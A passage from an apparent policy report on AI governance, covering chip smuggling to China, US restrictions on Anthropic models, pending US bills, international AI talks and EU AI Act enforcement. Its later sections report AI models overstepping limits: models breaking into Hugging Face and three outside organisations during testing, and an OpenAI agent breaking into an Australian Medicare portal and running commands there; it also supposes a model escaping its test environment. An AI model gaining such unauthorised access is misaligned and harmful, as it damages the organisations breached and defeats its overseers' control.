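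The second method started from the black market inside China. The researchers multiplied the probable number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gave a total of about 700,000 chips. They combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first because it rests on specific cases.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of those servers to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility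 that none of the missing chips went to China.

The detection rate is even less certain. The researchers based it partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected, and put it between 10% and 80%. Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and from ChinaTalk fall in a similar range, but they add limited support because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figures, and Epoch AI used parts of its method for the black market.

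Even the low end of the range is a substantial leak. One $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough that Nvidia carried out an on-site inspection, and Epoch AI still lists those chips among the alleged cases. The flow also seems to have tripled between 2024 and 2025, as newer chips became available and the United States tightened its controls.

The controls have still put China at a considerable disadvantage. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers are unlikely to get repairs from Nvidia. If the median estimate is right, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with roughly 12 million in the United States. Chinese developers can still get advanced chips, but the controls have probably kept them from getting nearly as many as their American competitors. That is a partial success if the goal is to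 slow China's progress, but much less reassuring if the goal is to keep a dangerous capability out of China altogether, since such a capability might require only a few thousand chips.

### Access to American models

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos, over cybersecurity concerns. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reported on June 27 that the government had relaxed the ban but was still deciding which companies could use the models. OpenAI had agreed to let officials screen the users of its new model.

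The rest of the ban ended within days. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes Anthropic promising to begin restoring access the next day. By July 1, ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) described the "weekslong" ban as over.

The government can cut off access to a hosted model much faster than it can cut off access to compute. Customers use a hosted model through the developer's or a cloud company's servers, so the company can close their accounts the same day, wherever they are. After a ban on chip sales, customers can keep using the chips they already have.

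A ban works only while the developer keeps the weights private, because an order to the developer will not retrieve published copies. A ban also costs American companies revenue and gives foreign customers a reason to find a supplier that Washington cannot block. Both effects would have grown if the June restrictions had lasted longer.

The episode also shows how an administration can use trade powers for something close to safety regulation. Officials worried about what the models could do, so they controlled who could use them. Such controls do not determine how a company should test a model, or what it may do with the model internally before anyone else has access. In November the bureau removed the diffusion framework's control on model weights from the regulations, so the 2026 restrictions left no permanent rule.

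### Safety rules for American developers

The 2018 export control law lets the Commerce Department block chip exports, but it does not let the department require US developers to test models for dangerous abilities before using them domestically. Congress would have to pass a law to create a general testing requirement, and it has not done so. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor as of mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

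For now, the federal government relies largely on agreements with the companies and on pressure from the White House. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups welcomed the companies' promises of greater openness but complained that the companies decide how much these voluntary promises cover. They asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits.

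The US government can put considerable pressure on AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. It also describes government approval before a model's release as already the administration's approach in practice. Companies have good reasons to comply, since the same government decides on their exports and contracts. But a later president could drop these demands in a day, and other countries have no statute to consult to learn what American developers must do.

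By early December there were three major bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
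| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval to release a model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government can limit the pace of development |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes that version, which proposed uniform national rules on audits and incident reports to replace a "patchwork" of state laws. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined Trahan's revision, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy.

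These bills would regulate developers and their models, but do little about data centres directly. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating compute. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input to limit. The center could also require human oversight of development, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

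A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would affect data centres indirectly. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent their compute, so they would probably need their cloud companies' help to guarantee this.

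The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the compute used in frontier training runs kept growing at its recent pace, it would increase elevenfold in that time.

Someone would also need to check compliance with a limit on compute. If the center allowed a developer to double its training compute each year, it would have to know how much the developer had used. For a developer that rents its chips, the cloud company's records could provide an independent figure, as Heim and colleagues proposed. For Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the government evaluators inside the company would probably have to check the figure.

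## What has the United States accepted and refused in international AI talks?

The United States decided on its own to impose chip controls and the 2026 model restrictions. It has taken part in most major international meetings on AI since 2023 and signed several declarations, but none of these declarations obliges it to limit what American companies do with their compute. The Biden administration helped write international principles on AI safety. The Trump administration rejects "global governance" of AI, but it has signed a non-binding declaration in India and agreed to discuss AI risks with China.

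| Date and place | Proposal | US response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Park | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | None |
| March 2024, UN General Assembly | Resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Led the drafting | None |
| September 2024, Council of Europe | Treaty on AI and human rights | Signed | Binds only states that ratify |
| February 2025, Paris | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | None |
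| February 2026, New Delhi | Declaration on AI cooperation | Signed | None |
| June 2026, Washington | Joint statement on AI opportunity | Led and signed | None |
| July 2026, Geneva | UN dialogue on AI governance | Sent a White House adviser | None |
| September 2026, Washington | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Political commitment |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed, according to the US Treasury Secretary | Political commitment |

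### From Bletchley to Paris

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global summit on AI safety, which the British government held in November 2023. MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology, counts 28 signatories. The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that governments should cooperate to understand the risks. The declaration set no limits on developers.

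In March 2024 the United States led the first UN General Assembly resolution devoted to AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution encourages governments to make AI safe and to help poorer countries benefit from it, but it is only a recommendation.

The Biden administration came closest to a binding commitment in September 2024, when it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. States that ratify the convention must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Biden left office without ratifying it. Ratification would probably have changed little for data centres, because the convention gives each state considerable freedom in applying it to private companies and exempts national security.

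US policy changed at the Paris summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. About 60 countries, including China, supported a statement calling for AI to be inclusive and sustainable. The United States refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United Kingdom also refused, partly because it thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. The US refusal was a political signal, since the statement was non-binding and the United States could have signed it without changing any law.

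### New Delhi

A year later the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, led the US delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he argued that people will not get the benefits of AI if officials and central authorities control its use.

The United States nevertheless signed the summit's declaration, as did China, Russia, Iran, the United Kingdom and the European Union. According to MeriTalk, the declaration has seven "pillars", including economic growth, AI for science, secure and trusted AI, and "democratizing AI resources". Taken seriously, democratizing resources might require the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, to share some of it, but the declaration is non-binding and leaves each government to decide what the phrase means.

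Neither the Paris text nor the New Delhi text was binding, so legal force cannot explain why the United States responded to them differently. MeriTalk describes a change in tone and priorities since the earlier summits, and the emphasis on growth and adoption probably made the Indian text easier for Washington to accept. The administration seems willing to sign international statements about AI as long as they give no international body authority over AI.

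### Pax Silica and "innovation sovereignty"

By then the State Department had started its own forum, Pax Silica. Launched in December 2025, it brings together US partners to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and energy for AI, and to depend less on China. Its founding members included Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). More countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a second summit in Washington on June 25 and 26, 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, put the total at 24 signatories.

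At that summit Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, proposed "innovation sovereignty". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) contrasts this with the "digital sovereignty" many governments want, which Helberg takes to mean building and controlling every layer of the technology at home. He argues that this wastes money on copying what others already make, and that a country is better off specialising, working with trusted partners and contributing to the next breakthrough. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau was blunter, urging the audience to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing at the United Nations and at a rival organisation led by China.

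Helberg has a point about cost, since few countries could afford to reproduce Nvidia, TSMC and a frontier developer within their borders. But innovation sovereignty is about how to divide up production. A country can contribute excellent research or minerals and still have no say over the rules for the models it uses, and it may not even be sure of access to them. Washington restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in the same month as the summit. Tanner and colleagues, summarising a private discussion among policy experts in July, report that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

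Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) describes some partners as "walking a tightrope". The European Union joined Pax Silica while stressing digital sovereignty, an idea Helberg had called "backward and counterproductive". An Emirati minister said the UAE wanted "strategic autonomy" through cooperation with trusted partners.

Thirty-five governments, including the United States, signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* at the summit. In the text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they recognise the importance of compute and chip manufacturing and express a "desire" to pursue an approach that promotes entrepreneurship. A statement of desire is easy to sign, and governments could sign this one without joining Pax Silica, as Italy did, according to Decode39's *America's new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies*.

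Pax Silica's most concrete project is a digital platform to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. The initiative may still make the supply of AI hardware more reliable, but it does not offer an alternative set of safety rules.

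### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

In February 2026, the United States voted in the UN General Assembly against appointing the 40 experts on the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, assesses the evidence on AI. Governments discuss that evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN also set up.

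The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July. The report warns that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. It also argues that countries differ partly in their capacity to influence how AI develops, so giving people access to a chatbot would not close the gap. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work, though Bengio told UN News (2026) that the world lacks "the right national or even international governance tools".

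According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the report attributes about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China. These percentages match those in Epoch AI's cluster list, which records where clusters are located, so they support the claim that three-quarters of this computing power is in the United States, but not that the United States controls it. The list includes only the clusters that researchers managed to find, so they may not be the 500 largest.

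The Global Dialogue's first session, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, was open to all 193 UN member states. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system to govern AI and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. That target would burden the United States most, because developers there are installing gas turbines to avoid waiting for grid connections. The United States took part at the working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke in favour of AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

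The meeting imposed no obligations, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building up countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Even with full American support, then, the dialogue might not have moved quickly towards rules on frontier models.

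Eleven days after the dialogue opened, China began its own conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States is not a member. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* quotes Xi Jinping warning that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Tanner and colleagues report that some experts thought the organisation was more about optics than clear commitments. Others made much the same complaint about Pax Silica.

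### The agreement with China

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The United States had been unwilling to accept this kind of arrangement from the United Nations.

The two governments described the same commitments slightly differently. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said that both had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and that the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese government's statement refers to AI throughout and puts the exchange "in" November.

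Neither account makes clear what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other. If an experimental Chinese model escaped its test environment and got into an American bank's network, Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington quickly, but the published terms do not say that it must. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

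A channel like this could still be valuable, though it would do little to prevent accidents. Its main purpose is to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which depends more on a quick, credible message than on a legal duty.

Kratsios quickly set a limit on the talks, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20, the group of major economies whose summit it hosts in December, not to govern AI.

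It is unclear whether officials held the November round as a separate meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes still described the round as due. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, which would have been the part of the talks most relevant to developers.

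Trump and Xi met for an hour on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm words and a brief hug. The best account of what they agreed on AI comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. He said both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

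Bessent said at one point that the commitment covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered only "major" operations. The first version would affect a drone that picks its own target, while the second might affect only the decision to start an offensive. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer studies each decision or merely approves a list. The commitment goes beyond the one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the commitment Bessent described does not apply to civilian developers or their data centres.

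On November 19, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The new US limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December.

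### Does concentration explain the American position?

A simple explanation is that the United States refuses international rules because it has most of the compute. It has the most to lose from limits and can manage without other countries' computers.

The concentration of data centres in the United States does not explain the timing of its decisions to accept or refuse AI agreements. The country had about two-thirds of the world's AI-oriented data centre capacity in 2024, when the Biden administration sponsored a UN resolution and signed a treaty. Because data centres take years to build, its share cannot have been very different in February 2025, when Trump's officials refused to sign the Paris declaration three weeks after he took office. The same administration signed a declaration in New Delhi a year later, when the country had at least as large a share of the world's compute. Britain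 also refused to sign in Paris, despite hosting very little data centre capacity.

Concentration might instead explain why neither president accepted a binding international limit on American compute. This argument is better but hard to test, because none of the declarations and resolutions proposed such a limit, and countries with hardly any AI chips have not bound themselves to one either. A serious proposal for verified limits on AI development would come closest to a test, but the United States has not yet faced one.

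Hosting most of the world's AI compute lets the United States refuse international agreements with little consequence to itself. Other countries can carry on much as planned if a country with one small cluster stays out of an agreement, but if the United States stays out, the agreement loses nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute. Other countries also have few ways to retaliate. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory withhold chipmaking machines or chips, but the Netherlands has joined Pax Silica and Taiwan has endorsed its principles. The United States can therefore choose to lead international talks or obstruct them, and it has done both within two years.

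### Rivalry, ideology, industry and alarm

American officials most often cite competition with China as their reason. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, and Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Rivalry also helps explain Pax Silica. Chinese models are cheap and improving, and the administration wants other countries to build on American technology before they settle on China's.

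But Biden also saw China as a rival, and he supported international principles on AI while introducing the first broad chip controls. Rivalry can lead to cooperation, since two competitors with dangerous technology have good reason to avoid misunderstandings. His administration held talks on AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. Rivalry therefore explains the United States' choice of partners and its willingness to talk to China better than it explains the change in Paris.

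Ideology fits the change much better, because the change came with a new administration that had different views on regulation. Describing the next phase of Pax Silica, Helberg said "we believe in AI opportunity, not AI trepidation", according to Lokmat Times, an Indian news outlet. Landau told the Pax Silica summit that companies, not governments, had built the technological frontier. The administration took a similar position at home in June, when an executive order set up a voluntary system for government access to new models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

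The administration consistently objects to foreign or international authority over American technology, but not to government power over AI in general, so "sovereignty" describes its position better than "deregulation". That same month it restricted access to Anthropic's models, and it has since tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. In June the G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes the United States, also called for AI systems suited to children's ages.

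There is less evidence for industry influence. Technology executives do have access to leaders. Heads of AI companies joined the G7 summit in France for a working lunch, and senior figures from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic sit on a new UN-backed commission on AI. Companies also lobbied against Biden's worldwide licensing of chips before Trump dropped it. But access does not show that companies wrote the American position on global governance, and they don't all want the same thing. Prominent people in technology joined calls for stricter regulation in the weeks before the September agreement.

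Public alarm may explain why AI rose so high on Trump and Xi's agenda that month. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes this to fears of catastrophic risks to humanity. The earlier talks under Biden show that dialogue was possible without such alarm, although the alarm probably made new talks more urgent. It did not lead to limits on what developers may build, and by November Trump was again speaking against global rules.

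## Can countries regulate AI effectively without the United States?

Countries can regulate how people use AI within their borders without US help, and regulators in a large market can set conditions for the AI products sold there. Other countries have little power over the training of frontier models, because the best-resourced developers are American and most AI compute is on American soil. Their success also depends heavily on whether the US government merely stays out of an agreement or tries to obstruct it.

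### Rules on development, products and use

Development rules govern how companies build models, for example by capping the compute used in a training run or the total number of AI chips. Product rules set conditions for offering a model or service to customers. Usage rules govern what people and organisations do with AI, whoever made it.

| Type of rule | Who must comply | Who can enforce it | What evasion looks like |
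|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Developers and data centre operators | The host state, or the home state of the developer or operator | Moving a training run, splitting it between sites, hiding chips |
| Products | Companies that want to sell in a market | Any state whose market they won't give up | Keeping the best model for internal use, selling through intermediaries |
| Use | Local people and organisations | The state where they are | Using AI secretly, or running a downloaded model on a private computer |

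If every country except the United States agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁷ operations, about twice what Grok 4 used, they could enforce the cap on their own companies abroad and within their own borders, which contain about 28% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI could still exceed the cap in Texas. If China stayed out as well, the participants would host only 18% of the world's AI compute, and about half of that would also be within US legal reach. The cap would not apply to most frontier training unless Congress passed a similar law. If Congress later did so, the other countries' cap would keep American developers from moving their largest runs to the Gulf.

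A product rule works through access to a country's customers rather than control over chips, so its strength depends on how much a company wants that market. Australia, a mid-sized market, required AI services to keep under-18s away from explicit content from March 2026, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. *After Social Media, Australia Vows Crackdown On AI Services* (Sen, 2026) reports that, a week before the deadline, the country's internet regulator found that over half of the services it reviewed had not publicly committed to meeting it. Some of these services may have been preparing to comply without announcing it.

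Rules on how AI is used are the easiest for a country to apply alone. Under EU rules that took effect in August 2026, a shop that uses AI cameras to read customers' emotions must put up a notice, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The requirement applies whether the software runs in Frankfurt or Ohio. A shop could ignore it and hope nobody complains, but the same is true of hygiene rules. Rules on use are weakest against people who already intend to commit serious crimes, which is why Sastry and colleagues want governments to oversee training as well.

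Many laws mix these types. India's rules of February 2026 require large online platforms to label AI-generated media, run automated checks for unlawful material and remove illegal content within hours. In July the BBC reported that Instagram had allegedly run paid advertisements in India that led users to child sexual abuse material. Within a day, the government ordered Meta to disable the content and to explain itself within a week. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) describes a gap between India's legal authority and its control over the systems that moderate content. But that gap has little to do with Meta being American, because a government would have much the same trouble with a domestic platform whose software its officials did not run.

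### How the EU AI Act reaches a model trained in Texas

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI from outside the United States. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, when companies offer them in the EU, regardless of the companies' nationality or where the models were trained.

A company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to customers in Paris must comply with the EU's AI Act because it offers the model in the EU. It must document how the model works, give technical information to businesses that build on it, publish a summary of the training data, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and appoint a representative in the EU. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic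 risk". The company must then also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. Only the Commission's AI Office can enforce them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and its powers began on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to take a model off the market.

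An order to withdraw from the European market would usually cost a developer more than a fine. For example, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, could be fined at most €1.2 billion, but withdrawing would cost it €8 billion in sales each year. It might accept an occasional fine, but it would be much more reluctant to lose all of its European customers. American courts generally don't enforce foreign governments' fines, so the Commission would have to rely on a company's European assets and sales to collect, and a developer with neither could ignore the fine.

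The powers have already changed the Commission's bargaining position, because a company that refuses a formal request now risks a fine. In the spring of 2026, before the powers began, the Commission had to ask for access to new American models with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI offered access to its model, but the Commission held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, according to The Decoder. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that a Commission spokesman promised to secure access to Mythos, if needed, once the powers began in August.

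The Commission still has no right to send inspectors into a data centre in Texas. It relies on the developer to report how much compute a training run used and what the safety tests found. In November, civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. In an open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims. American help would be valuable because US officials could check the data centre's records on site.

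### Who signed the Code of Practice

Companies can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

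Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it. It has to show its compliance in another way and can expect closer questioning. The signatures are evidence that most leading American developers want to stay in the European market, but they don't show how carefully each company follows the code. This code is easy to confuse with a separate one on labelling AI-generated content, which has more than 180 signatories, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

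### Delays and American pressure

The EU has postponed a large part of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed them until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package also added a ban, in force since December 2, 2026, on AI tools that produce sexual images of children, or of adults who have not consented.

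The US government had been pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital regulations hurt American companies. In April the US mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice. In August Trump also threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries with such regulations, which would use US dominance of the chip supply against foreign regulators. Days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules.

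It is hard to know how much of the delay Washington caused. In July 2025, more than 40 European business leaders, including the head of Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. The parts that were not delayed suggest that American influence was limited. The model rules affect American frontier developers most directly, yet the AI Office's powers over those developers began on schedule, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the proposed delay did not directly affect those powers. If American pressure had been decisive, they would have been the obvious powers to postpone.

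Pressure could still affect how boldly the Commission uses its powers. A threat to withhold chips would worry European governments far more than a complaint about paperwork, and officials might settle for a mild remedy without acknowledging the reason.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

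OpenAI had already admitted in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for programmers, during security tests. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies in November for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since. The Commission had not announced a fine or ordered any company to withdraw a model.

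The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission could argue that a company's duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life, at least once some version of it is on the market. That argument is harder to make for a model that the company never puts on the market, even if it is more dangerous than any model that customers can buy.

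Accounts differ on how quickly the EU learned of the incidents. A Commission official quoted by Euronext said both companies had told the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The Commission may have known before Parliament did.

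The office is small for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Pour Demain, a policy organisation cited in the Lawfare article, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. National authorities are behind too. Yicai reports that only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a single contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. More staff and faster national governments would help a good deal, and Europe can make both changes without outside permission.

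### The Brussels effect

EU rules sometimes change products sold outside the EU. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies want access to the EU's large market, and following its strict rules everywhere can be cheaper than making a different version for each country. This is the "de facto" form of the effect. In the "de jure" form, other governments copy the rules into their own laws.

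Bradford's theory requires more than a large market. The regulator must be competent and willing to set strict rules, the rules must protect something that can't easily move away (such as consumers), and dividing production between markets must be costly for companies. The last condition is the most doubtful for AI, because it holds for only some parts of the business.

Training a model separately for each market is hard, but varying access to the finished model is much easier. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model won't train another for Europe just to satisfy a documentation rule. If it tests the model for dangerous abilities and fixes a problem before release, American and Japanese customers benefit too. But it can switch features on or off based on a customer's location. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models (which handle images as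 well as text) from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did not allow companies based in the EU to use them directly.

The American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 had a similar worldwide effect within a few hours. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave the company ninety minutes to limit Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to US citizens. Anthropic could not set up the checks in time, so it withdrew both models everywhere. With more notice, it might have separated its customers by citizenship, which suggests that the Brussels effect will be strongest where a rule is hard to implement country by country.

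There is only suggestive evidence that EU rules have changed companies' behaviour worldwide. Signatories of the Code of Practice must document how they assess and reduce severe risks, and those plans normally cover the same models they sell elsewhere. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the code existed, so the code may have done more to sustain the practice than to start it. The evidence that EU rules have influenced laws elsewhere has the same weakness. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, much as the EU does, but its drafters could also draw on what companies already did voluntarily. South Korea's AI law, in effect since January 2026, follows the EU more visibly by placing extra duties on "high-impact" systems.

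Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the de facto effect would be particularly likely for high-risk systems from large American companies. The Omnibus has delayed the rules for high-risk systems, so nobody can properly test the prediction until at least December 2027.

García-Herrero and Dutta object that a government with rules but no compute of its own is vulnerable, because whoever controls the technology can withdraw it. This is a strong argument about dependence but a weaker one about product rules. If a developer leaves Europe to avoid a safety test, Europeans lose a useful product, but the rule has partly worked because the untested model is not on sale there. However, if hospitals and ministries already rely on the model and their government cannot do without it, the regulator may decide not to enforce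 the rule at all.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages released to Parliament.

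| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent fails to get non-public data from a health research institute, then breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after a review of past agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
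| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the weakness in its system |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been told |

The agent ran commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

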